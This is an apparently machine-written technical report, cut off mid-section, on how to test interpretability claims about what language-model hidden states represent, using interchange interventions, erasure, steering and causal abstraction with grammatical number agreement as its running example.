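# Intervention tests for claims about what a model's hidden states represent

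## What a representation claim says and what an intervention can show

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next or fill a gap. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for each token position, called a hidden state, which later layers use as input. In the base version of BERT, a model that fills in masked words, each hidden state has 768 numbers.

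Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Many of their findings are representation claims, which state that part of a hidden state carries a named variable and that the network uses this variable to produce some behaviour. The site is the layer and token position, or the set of such pairs, where the variable is supposed to be.

English verbs agree with their subjects, so a model should score "is" above "are" after "The author" and do the reverse after "The authors". A researcher might claim that a direction at a middle layer carries whether the subject is singular or plural, and that the model uses this direction to choose the verb form. This report calls that the number claim. It is similar to claims people actually make. For example, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies an axis for verb number in six models,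 from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. Figures given for the number claim are illustrative unless a study is named.

### Directions, probes and features

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) uses a toy example to explain why a concept might be represented by a direction rather than by one of the 768 numbers. A purely linear network might encode "noun" as (1, 0, 0) and "singular" as (0, 1, 0). If these are changed to (0.5, −3, 2) and (1.5, 7, 4) and the weights are adjusted to match, the network behaves exactly as before, so it doesn't need a separate number for each concept. Real networks have nonlinear steps that somewhat favour single positions, but single units still tend to seem to represent a mix of unrelated things. The paper mentions a unit in an image classifier that responded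 to both lipstick and wild boars.

A direction is an axis through the space of hidden states, which one can write as a list *b* of unit length. The coordinate of a hidden state *h* along it is the sum of the products, entry by entry:

$$\lambda = b \cdot h = \sum_i b_i h_i$$

With *h* = (2, 1, 3) and *b* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the coordinate is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. The number claim is that singular subjects give coordinates towards one end of the axis and plural subjects towards the other. A few axes together form a subspace.

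The oldest way to find a candidate direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the variable from the hidden state. If the probe succeeds on inputs outside its training set, the variable is decodable. The weights of a linear probe are a direction, so when the probe succeeds, researchers can test that direction.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It translates each hidden state into a much longer list, 32 times as long in Solinsky and Pakhomov's case, in which only a few dozen entries differ from zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

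$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z - b_d$$

TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and offsets *b* to reduce the squared distance between *h* and its reconstruction. Each entry of *z* is a feature, and the corresponding column of *W*<sub>d</sub> is that feature's direction. People name a feature after reading texts on which it is active, so the name is a hypothesis. For example, Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge.

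### Changing the state and measuring the result

Researchers intervene on hidden states to test whether a network uses the information that can be decoded from them. Erasure removes the part of a hidden state that lies along a direction or subspace. In an interchange, also called activation patching, the researcher runs the network on a source input, saves a hidden state, and copies all or part of it into the run on a base input. Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction to the hidden state and doesn't need a second input.

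The effect needs a unit. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the pair "The author" and "The authors" and scores each run by a logit difference, the model's raw score for "is" minus its raw score for "are". Call this *m*. Say *m* is +3 for "The author" and −3 for "The authors". Replacing the whole input then moves the output by 6 logits, and this is the total effect, *T*. Every other effect becomes a fraction of it:

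$$T = m_{\text{base}} - m_{\text{source}}, \qquad \text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{base}} - m_{\text{edited}}}{T}$$

If an interchange along the number direction lowers *m* from +3 to +1.5, the effect is 1.5/6, or a quarter of *T*. Interchange intervention accuracy counts only flipped answers, so it would miss this effect, because "is" still has the higher logit. The size of the shift in logits is also hard to judge without *T*. In a model where swapping the whole input moved *m* by only 2, a shift of 1.5 would be three quarters of the total effect.

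Measuring effects in this unit also reveals an assumption in the number claim. If singular and plural sit at opposite ends of one axis, erasing the axis should leave the model favoring neither verb form, with an effect near one half for both singular and plural inputs. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that removing plural features from plural subjects made Pythia-70m, a small open model, produce singular verbs, while intervening on the matching singular features was less effective. They infer that the model marks plural and represents singular as the absence of that mark, and they report similar results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. Under that scheme, erasure should shift the output most of the way to "is" for a plural input and change it little for a singular one. A probe could tell singular from plural under either scheme.

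### Decodable, influential, used

"The model represents number" can mean that grammatical number is decodable from a hidden state, that changing that state changes the verb, or that the model uses the number information in that state to choose the verb. Only the third is the claim at issue. The first two are much easier to show, and papers often establish one of them and then conclude the third.

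A probe can decode a property from a model's hidden states even if the model has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis found brain regions predictive of social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper describes a similar result in a BERT with random weights, where a simple probe on the hidden states recovered the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy. The probe can do this because random weights preserve a good deal of information about the input words.

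Trained networks also contain information they don't use. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues removed units from four image classifiers and found only a weak relationship between the units that probes pick out and the units whose removal harms performance. Removing highly selective units did little damage, and sometimes none. For grammatical number, Solinsky and Pakhomov report that more features in Pythia-70m mark plural nouns than affect the verb.

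It is just as common for editing a direction in the hidden states to change a model's output even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, edited BERT's hidden states at words that were neither nouns nor verbs, along a random eight-dimensional subspace that stood for nothing in particular. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by a factor of 52.8 on average. A network's later layers are trained on hidden states of a certain kind, and a large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt them.

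A null result also does not prove that a model makes no use of a representation. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. On sentences with a second cue like this, Hao and Linzen's edit at the subject position alone had no effect on BERT's accuracy, because the subject's number was still available elsewhere. They say that their method can never prove that BERT does *not* use a linear encoding, since the method might fail to find the encoding.

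### Harding's three conditions

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) requires the stronger claim to meet three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept, and proposes a test for each.

The first is information: the hidden states must bear information about the variable. A probe is enough to test this, and the logic can be made exact. The mutual information between the variable *Z* and the hidden state *h* is

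$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains once *h* is known. A probe's expected loss can never be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees a minimum of information. If half the subjects are plural, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the hidden states carry at least 0.8.

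The second condition is use, which a probe alone can't establish. Harding asks for an intervention that makes the variable harder to decode and leaves the hidden state otherwise unchanged. If the network then performs worse, it was using the information. The variable must become harder to decode for *every* plausible probe, because nobody knows which way of decoding it the later layers resemble. Probes for all other properties must give about the same results as before. Harding uses verb number to show what goes wrong otherwise. When BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us", it correctly scores "waves" above "wave". A researcher reduces the information about number and correctly predicts that the two forms will now score about equally. But the edit has also scrambled the information about which word depends on which, and that could have produced the same result.

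Erasure is the natural but imperfect intervention for this condition. The best-known version fits linear probes one after another and removes each probe's direction. A nonlinear decoder may still recover the variable afterward, and the removal can disturb any property whose directions overlap with the ones removed.

The third and least familiar condition is that the hidden state must be able to *mis*represent the variable. This distinguishes representation from correlation, since smoke correlates with fire but cannot misrepresent it. When a representation is wrong, the error should help to explain a failure. Harding's test therefore starts from an input on which the network does badly, changes the hidden state so that probes for the variable come closer to the true answer, and checks whether the output improves. Testing the number claim this way requires prompts on which the model picks the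 wrong verb. If the hidden state at the site has a plural coordinate although the subject is singular, moving the coordinate to the singular side should correct the verb. If the coordinate was already right, the mistake arose elsewhere, and the number direction does not explain it. Few tests of representation claims include this step, perhaps because it needs inputs on which the model fails.

In this scheme, interchange is a way of setting the variable to a chosen value. It bears on use, since the claim predicts which verb should follow, and it can bear on misrepresentation if the source is an input that the model handles correctly. Harding notes that interchange assumes that the source's hidden state itself represents the variable correctly, and that base and source are represented alike in every other respect. Choosing the sentences carefully makes these assumptions plausible but doesn't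 guarantee them.

Harding treats representation as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on what one wants to explain, and does not offer the conditions as a full definition. That seems right, but it leaves open how much a positive result should count.

### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) holds that data support a claim only if the claim fits them and would very probably have fitted them less well had it been false. The second requirement is what makes a test severe. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) apply it to neural networks by having researchers ask how likely their method is to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent, if it is.

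A change in output after an intervention on the hidden state is consistent with the claim that a particular direction represents number, but it is almost no evidence for it. Random directions also changed BERT's output, so the output would almost certainly have changed even if the proposed direction did not represent number.

A sharper prediction does better. Suppose the researcher predicts that an interchange will move the score towards the source's verb, and this happens in 18 of 20 pairs. If a meaningless direction moved each pair the right way half the time, independently, a result at least that good would have a probability of about 0.0002. (The pairs are not really independent when one direction serves for all of them, so the true figure is larger. This is a reason to run the whole procedure on a control direction and not rely on the arithmetic.)

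Even so, the test is severe only against the rival hypothesis it rules out. Mayo illustrates this with swans. One white swan refutes "all swans are black" but hardly tests "90% of swans are white", because other percentages remain possible. Similarly, a result of 18 pairs out of 20 rules out a meaningless direction but may not count against the possibility that the direction carries the number of the *nearest noun* rather than the subject. If every prompt is like "The author", the subject is always the nearest noun, so both hypotheses predict the same result. The prompts in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separate them because each contains a subject and a distractor noun, and only the subject's number determines the verb. If the number claim is true, an interchange from a source that differs only in the distractor should therefore leave the verb unchanged.

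Hao and Linzen's main experiment shows how much a good prediction strengthens an intervention test. They reflected BERT's hidden states to the opposite side of a number subspace and said what each outcome would mean. Accuracy near 50% would show only that the edit had removed number information, while accuracy near zero would show that it had written in the opposite number. When they applied the edit at layer 8 to every token position, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%, far below the 50% expected if the edit had only damaged the model and left it guessing between two verbs. The edit also did no harm to predictions for words other than nouns and verbs.

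Two details weaken this evidence slightly. The main figures come from whichever of nine combinations of strength and dimension had the largest effect, which makes the effect look larger, although the other settings reportedly gave the same kind of result. Also, editing only the subject's position at layer 8 lowered accuracy no further than 57.5%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that BERT uses a linear encoding of grammatical number, and evidence against the claim that at layer 8 this encoding is found only at the subject's position.

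### The demand for falsifiable claims

In interpretability, the demand that claims be falsifiable goes back to Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They were reacting to methods that produce attractive pictures, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Many of these maps had turned out to look nearly the same after researchers reset the classifier's weights.

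They propose rewriting a hypothesis until it can be falsified, and they work through an example in four versions. The first, that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of what networks do, cannot be falsified because nobody can say what "foundation" excludes. The second predicts that such neurons exist, which could be false, but finding them would explain little. The third predicts that removing them lowers accuracy. The fourth and strongest predicts that accuracy will fall *in proportion* to a neuron's selectivity, on inputs that contain its feature. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons, and the result that would favour that rival. The claim "we changed the state and the output moved" is at best as strong as the third version.

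Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the current version of this complaint in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They grant that causal methods come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than heatmaps did, but they object to the features those methods find. Many are unspecific, so intervening on them alters several behaviours at once. They are often inconsistent, so the same intervention works on one input and fails on a similar one. They are also underdetermined, because several distinct features can influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to identify the one responsible. One of their cases is a feature for refusing requests, which researchers found using chat-formatted text and which did not carry over to ordinary web text. They argue that a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success and failure. They rate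 four families of methods for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictive power, and none passes on all three. Sparse autoencoders get two "maybes" and a fail. These ratings are judgements in a position paper, and someone else might score a few of them differently, but the three complaints describe measurable properties.

Several results could count against the claim that a direction in the hidden states represents grammatical number. Moving along the direction might change the verb's tense as well as its number. It might work for "author" but fail for "sheep", which has the same form in singular and plural. A second direction, at right angles to the first, might switch just as many verbs between singular and plural. None of these results would clearly refute the claim, because it doesn't specify an exact layer, a token position, a range of sentences or an effect size. A researcher who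 wanted to keep the claim could always interpret it to fit the results.

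## Stating the claim so that a result could contradict it

A version of the number claim that could fail has to name a site, a set of inputs and an expected effect before anyone runs the interchange. For an imaginary 12-layer model it might look like this:

| Item | Number claim |
|---|---|
| Variable and values | Number of the grammatical subject: singular or plural |
| Site | Output of layer 8, at the last token before the verb |
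| Inputs | English prompts such as "The key" and "The key to the cabinet", with each noun singular or plural |
| Behaviour | The logit difference *m* between "is" and "are" |
| Expected change | An interchange along *b* from a source whose subject has the other number moves *m* towards the source's verb, on average by at least half of *T* |
| Results against the claim | A smaller average effect, or a shift of more than a tenth of *T* when the source differs only in its second noun |

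Half of *T* is justified here because, with *m* at +3 and *T* at 6 logits, a shift of that size brings *m* to zero, where the model's preferred verb changes. *T* has to come from pairs that differ in the subject, because swapping only the second noun should barely change the output and would leave a divisor close to zero.

Published results can help in guessing a realistic effect size. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used prompts of this form in Pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers. At the last token, they replaced the output of one attention head with its value from the source. An attention head is a component that moves information between token positions. The average *m* was +3.48 for the base and −3.48 for the source, and the replacement moved the base average to −1.25. The effect was (3.48 + 1.25)/6.96, or 0.68 of *T*,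 so requiring an effect of half of *T* is not too demanding.

The claim should also cover both orders of each pair, because swapping base and source can change the result a great deal. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), copying a state from a multiple-choice question with digits as answer labels into one with the original labels moved the answer to the source's position on 92.4–95.8% of pairs. In the opposite order, the answer moved to the source's position on only 45.3–49.3% of pairs, although the model answered 95.0% of the digit-labelled questions correctly. Grammatical number may well behave the same way, since Solinsky and Pakhomov found evidence that models mark the plural and leave the singular unmarked.

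### A small causal model of the task

Causal abstraction is a procedure for deriving the expected change. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat both the network and a short, readable algorithm as causal models, sets of variables with a rule for computing each one. They ask whether matching interventions on the two have matching results.

For the number claim, the algorithm's inputs are the subject and the second noun, if there is one. An intermediate variable *N* is singular or plural to match the subject. The output is "is" when *N* is singular and "are" when it is plural. The second noun does not affect *N* or the output.

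The next step is an alignment, which pairs each variable with a part of the network. The nouns go with their tokens, the output with the sign of *m*, and *N* with the coordinate along *b* at the site. To learn which coordinates mean "plural", the researcher runs the network on the prompts and labels each coordinate with the value *N* has for that prompt. If a singular and a plural prompt produce the same coordinate, no labelling is consistent and the abstraction fails before any intervention.

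The researcher then makes the same interchange in the algorithm and the network. In the algorithm, *N* takes its value from the source while the inputs remain those of the base. In the network, the researcher makes the usual interchange along *b*. The abstraction holds exactly if the two outputs agree for every base and source.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that makes more demanding predictions. Given two pairs of shapes, the model must output True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The proposed algorithm works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. In one example, the base is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). Each has one matching pair, so the correct output for both is False. If the base's answer for the first pair is replaced with the source's, both answers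 are "no match" and the output should be True. Copying the source's entire state could not produce this result, because the source's own output is False.

The number claim lacks this safeguard. Its only variable determines the verb, so the algorithm always predicts the source's verb. Copying all the hidden states from the source would produce the same verb.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

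Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair, so researchers report the share of matches. For a set *D* of pairs with base *x* and source *s*, interchange intervention accuracy is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output after the interchange} = \text{algorithm's output after the interchange}\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 if they aren't. The table below has eight pairs with invented results. It also scores the rival hypothesis that *b* carries the number of the nearest noun.

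| Base | Source | Predicted if *b* carries subject number | Predicted if *b* carries the nearest noun's number | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author | The authors | are | are | are |
| The keys | The key | is | is | is |
| The key to the cabinet | The keys to the cabinets | are | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinets | The key to the cabinet | is | is | is |
| The key to the cabinet | The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are |
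| The keys to the cabinets | The key to the cabinets | is | are | is |
| The key to the cabinet | The key to the cabinets | is | are | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | The keys to the cabinet | are | is | is |

Both hypotheses have an IIA of 1 on the first four pairs. On the last four, the subject-number hypothesis is correct for three pairs and the nearest-noun hypothesis for one. Over all eight pairs, their IIAs are 0.875 and 0.625.

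Pooling the pairs inflates the rival's score. If the hypotheses agree on 90 pairs and disagree on 10, a hypothesis that failed on all 10 could still have an IIA of 0.9. The score on the pairs where the hypotheses disagree should therefore be reported separately.

Eight pairs are also far too few for a real test. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) attach exact binomial confidence intervals to the error rates of their interpretations. For 7 successes out of 8, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0.47 to 0.997. Palumbo and colleagues also object, more basically, that IIA compares outputs without checking the values in between. They would also want the value decoded at each step to equal the value the algorithm computes. For the number claim, a decoder at the site should return "plural" for "The keys to the cabinet" and "singular" for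 "The key to the cabinets".

A high IIA can also come from a hypothesis with little content. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers and scored several small algorithms at each layer. Algorithms that keep the three numbers separate did well up to layer 4. By layer 11, only the algorithm whose intermediate variable is the finished sum still fitted. But that algorithm had a perfect score at every layer, including early ones where the network had not yet added anything, because its variable is the answer, and a large enough part of the hidden states always determines the answer. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off: an algorithm with more internal structure explains more but has more chances to be wrong.

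### Pairs on which the hypotheses disagree

Ordinary text contains few prompts in which the subject and the noun nearest the verb differ in number. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) starts from an agreement corpus of about 1.58 million sentences. Only 71,704 of them, under 5%, have between one and four attractors, which are nouns between the subject and verb that differ in number from the subject. A rule that matched the verb to the nearest noun would therefore be right about 95% of the time.

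Researchers therefore build their own prompts. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses a template with an adjective and a subject noun, followed by zero to three prepositional phrases that each contain an attractor. Some versions replace the subject noun with the invented word "wug" or "wugs", so the model cannot rely on having seen the noun with its verb.

An accuracy check rules out the nearest noun as the basis for *all* of the model's verb choices, since a model that always followed it would continue "The key to the cabinets" with "are". But *b* could still carry the nearest noun's number and influence the verb, while another direction carries the subject's number. Three findings give some reason to suspect this. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that language models do worse on agreement overall when an attractor intervenes. In *Causal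 Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), GPT-2 Medium favoured the correct verb more strongly when the intervening noun had the subject's number. The errors that Yao and colleagues found in the fully trained Pythia-1b were also on prompts with a noun whose number differed from the subject's.

One published example does separate the hypotheses, though it is only a single prompt. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, reflecting the hidden state along the number axis for "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. If the axis had carried the number of "cabinets", the reflection would have turned plural into singular and favoured "is".

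Of the last four pairs in the table, two require the verb to change and two require it to stay the same. A test needs both kinds, because a direction with no effect would pass wherever the verb should stay the same, and a direction that responded to a change in either noun would pass wherever the verb should change.

None of the eight pairs rules out a third hypothesis, that *b* represents the verb form the model is about to produce. This hypothesis makes the same predictions as the one about subject number, and is quite plausible at the last token before the verb. Testing other verbs helps a little to separate the two. The axis in *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* came from scores for "is", "are", "was" and "were", but steering along it also made a model write "artificial intelligence have". So the axis is not specific to those four words, though it might still represent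 "plural verb next". A better test would move the site back to the subject noun, "key", in "The key to the cabinet", where the next word is not a verb.

With only two possible verbs, a third hypothesis about a pair must predict the same verb as one of the first two. Tasks with more possible answers allow a cleaner design, and Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) have a very good one in *Mixing Mechanisms*. Their base prompt lists who loves what (Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie, Tim tea) and asks what Tim loves. The source prompt lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copy the last token's hidden state from the source into the base.

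Each hypothesis about that state predicts a different word. If the state holds a position in the list, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the base. If it holds the name Ann, the model should answer "ale". If it points directly at the source's answer, the model should answer "pie". If the interchange has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

The position hypothesis was the accepted one, and some of the strongest evidence for it came from lists of two or three items. With 20 items, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that it predicted the output well at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. They also note that their pairs can't distinguish a pointer to "pie" from a state that already contains the answer "pie", because both give the same result, much as subject number and the coming verb do. They needed a separate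 experiment to distinguish the pointer from the answer.

### Queries, candidate explanations and error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts the problem of rival hypotheses in general terms. An interpretability task, in its framework, consists of three choices. One is a distribution *μ* over queries, such as "which verb does the network prefer if this base receives that source's coordinate?" Another is a class of admissible explanations. The last is a measure *D* of the error between the network's answer and the explanation's answer. An explanation *e* then has a risk, its average error over the queries:

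$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here *S*<sub>e</sub>(*q*) is the answer that follows from *e*. The residual risk is the lowest risk in the class, and if it is high, no admissible explanation is adequate. When the queries are equally likely interchanges and each error counts as 0 or 1, IIA equals 1 minus the risk. In the table of eight pairs, subject number has an estimated risk of 0.125 and the nearest noun has 0.375. If those are the only candidates, the estimated residual risk is 0.125.

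A task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest risk. With only the first four pairs, the task is not identifiable, because both hypotheses have zero risk. A thousand more pairs of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval, but the hypotheses would still be tied, and a researcher should then report both.

The paper gives a small example in which even a preference for simplicity doesn't single out one explanation. A network copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, into two internal units *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose an explanation lists the units that matter and sets the others to zero. If we only check the network's output for each *X*, then "*A*", "*B*" and "both" are all perfect. Preferring fewer units rules out "both" but can't choose between *A* and *B*, which are interchangeable. If we instead intervene by setting *A* to 1 while *X*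 is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the explanation "*B*" predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 refutes "*A*" in the same way, leaving only "both".

If rival explanations remain, narrowing the claim, for instance to prompts without a second noun, cannot single out one perfect explanation. Each query is a condition that a perfect explanation has to meet, so dropping queries can let more candidates in but cannot disqualify any that met every condition. This assumes that at least one candidate is perfect. If none is, dropping queries can produce a single winner, but only by discarding queries on which the winner did worse than its rivals. A narrower claim may still be the honest one to make if the evidence covers only the narrower set of prompts.

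A realist could reply that the network runs one particular algorithm whether or not anyone can identify it. The paper accepts that this may be true, but notes that finding the algorithm requires evidence that singles it out, which is what identifiability means. A pragmatist could reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it is useful, for example because moving along *b* reliably changes the verb. The paper mostly agrees, but says that useful explanations need controls and error estimates too. The pragmatic reply seems right for someone who only wants to change verbs in prompts like the tested ones. It is less convincing when someone relies on the explanation for new prompts, where hypotheses that agreed on the tested prompts may make different predictions.

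### How much the evidence allows one to claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against the pragmatist that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would produce success on the test but failure at the real goal. More generally, they argue that the kind of evidence limits the kind of claim it can support, and they use Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to explain how.

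Their example is a model's refusal of requests. A probe that predicts refusal from a hidden state shows only that refusal is decodable there. If replacing the hidden state changes how often the model refuses, interventions at that site affect refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't make the site *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to avoid refusals. The top of the ladder concerns single cases, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with.

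Joshi and colleagues consider such counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which may be too pessimistic for neural networks. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without an edit and compare the results, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. But the comparison gives no reason to expect the same result on a prompt that nobody has run.

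They also annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. In roughly half, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported, as when a paper reports a patching result by saying that a component "encodes" something. The figure is rough because this is a pilot study and the count depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes".

Their remedy is to name the quantity measured, the interventions used and the hypotheses that the evidence does not rule out. A report of a successful test of the number claim might then read: "On prompts with at most one intervening noun, an interchange along *b* at layer 8 moves the verb preference by 0.6 of *T*. The results do not distinguish subject number from the form of the coming verb."

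### Data for building, selection and the final test

Even well-chosen pairs give a misleading score if the researcher also used them to form the claim. Researchers usually guard against this by dividing the data into three sets. They fit the direction on the building set, use the selection set to choose layers, positions and other settings, then freeze every choice and run the test set once. The sets should differ in their nouns and preferably in their sentence frames, since "The key to the cabinet" is hardly a new test for a direction fitted on "The key near the cabinet".

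Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs to find the components involved in agreement and a separate set of 192 to measure their effects. The resulting circuit, one attention head and 18 neurons, produced 83% of the total effect on the 192 pairs and 82% on 80 pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. They say that assembling the circuit involved several judgement calls, which makes the result on natural sentences more valuable. The benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) fixes the counterfactual input for every training, validation and test example, so entrants can't pick convenient ones afterwards.

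The site needs to be chosen with particular care because there are so many candidates. Suppose a researcher tries 12 layers and 5 token positions, with 20 pairs at each of the 60 sites, and that the interchange is meaningless at every site, so each pair moves the right way half the time. The chance that a given site gets at least 15 out of 20 is about 2%. If the sites are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is about 71%. A researcher who reports the best site's score on the same pairs used to choose it will therefore often have an impressive result even when the interchange is meaningless. The same problem arose in neuroscience, where what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls non-independent analyses produced spuriously large correlations between brain and behaviour.

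Fresh test pairs remove this error but not a second one. Choosing the site with the largest effect favours places where the hidden state strongly affects the output for any reason, including late layers where the verb has already been determined. The chosen site may therefore represent the upcoming verb rather than the subject's number, and new pairs of the same kind will confirm the wrong claim. Choosing the site by another criterion is safer, such as how well a probe recovers the subject's number when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. This also allows the intervention to contradict the claim, because no result could show that the claim is about the wrong site if the site is defined as wherever the effect is largest.

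*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* uses both practices. For verb agreement, it reports the axis at the layer where the effect was largest. For a second task, working out which of two people receives something, the author chose the layers on one set of prompts and tested them on new sentence frames and 40 new names. Flipping either of the two sites brought the score below 0.07, where 1 means always right and 0 means always reversed. The second result is better protected because it was tested on new prompts, although its layers were also chosen for their effect on the output.

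The choices to fix in advance include the rules for excluding prompts. Many studies keep only prompts that the model answers correctly. For verb agreement, this filter is likely to remove prompts with an opposite-number noun, which are the ones that separate the hypotheses. The filter may also have little benefit. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, training the interventions on Gemma-2-2b without it lowered the score only from 90.24 to 89.34.

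*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) gives an example of a claim that failed under these rules. The experiment copied intermediate states between problems in a multimodal model, using 16 pairs and target answers fixed beforehand. Some interventions changed the output, but the predicted answers did not appear. Without the targets, someone might have presented those changes as a success. The paper also notes that its 384 interventions were repetitions on 16 pairs, not 384 independent problems.

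After a failure like this, the researcher can look through the results and propose a better claim, perhaps with another site or variable. The old test pairs then become part of the building set, so the new claim needs new test pairs.

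## Choosing what to change in the hidden state and checking the change

After choosing the site and the prompts, a researcher must decide how to change the hidden state. Different changes test different claims, which a state with three numbers can illustrate. Suppose a singular prompt gives *h* = (2, 1, 3), whose coordinate along *b* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 2. Suppose also that all singular prompts have coordinates near 2 and all plural prompts have coordinates near 6. A plural source prompt gives *h*<sub>s</sub> = (4, 4.5, 1).

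### Erasure and replacement

Erasure subtracts the projection of *h* on *b*:

$$h - (b\cdot h)\,b = (2,1,3) - 2\,(0.6,0.8,0) = (0.8,\,-0.6,\,3)$$

Erasing the direction *b* sets the state's coordinate along *b* to 0. To erase a subspace, one computes *h* − *BB*<sup>T</sup>*h*, where the columns of *B* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. If the output hardly changes, that is evidence against the claim that the network depends on this part of the state. If the output changes a lot, the network depended on something along *b*, which may or may not be grammatical number. Erasure can't show that *b* is enough to determine the verb's form, because it doesn't replace the coordinate with the value for the opposite number.

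In this example, erasure sets the coordinate to zero, which is on the singular side of the midpoint, 4. A later layer that compares the coordinate with 4 would therefore treat every erased state as singular rather than undecided. Plural prompts would switch to "is" and singular prompts would not change. A model that marks only the plural would produce the same results, so interpreting this pattern requires first checking where the natural coordinates lie.

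A researcher can instead set the coordinate to its mean over all prompts or resample it from a randomly chosen prompt. If half the prompts are plural, the mean is 4, and setting the coordinate to 4 gives (3.2, 2.6, 3). That state is neutral between singular and plural, but no prompt produces it. A resampled value is always near 2 or 6, because it comes from a real prompt. Half the draws leave the grammatical number unchanged, so the average effect should be about half that of an interchange.

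The same choice arises for a whole component, such as an attention head, whose output can be replaced with zeros, with its mean, or with its output on another prompt (resampling). *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that these replacements test different claims. If later layers ignored the component completely, replacing its output with enormous numbers would change nothing. Researchers usually make the weaker claim that the component carries no information about this particular input that bears on the behaviour, though its typical values may matter. Resampling tests this weaker claim because it keeps the usual range of values but breaks their link to the prompt. Using zeros or the mean also removes the variation, which can harm the network even if the information was irrelevant.

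### Interchange and steering

An interchange along *b* gives the base state the source's coordinate:

$$h + (b\cdot h_s - b\cdot h)\,b = (2,1,3) + 4\,(0.6,0.8,0) = (4.4,\,4.2,\,3)$$

For a subspace, the formula is *h* + *BB*<sup>T</sup>(*h*<sub>s</sub> − *h*). This operation could refute the claim that changing the coordinate is enough to change the verb. It can't show that the network needs *b*, because another part of the state may also encode grammatical number and be able to switch the verb equally well.

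The opposite interchange keeps the base's coordinate along *b* and takes everything else from the source, which gives (1.6, 1.3, 1). If *b* holds all the number information the model uses at this site, the model should still predict "is". If it switches to "are", some of that information lies outside *b*.

Steering adds a multiple of a vector *v*:

$$h + \alpha v$$

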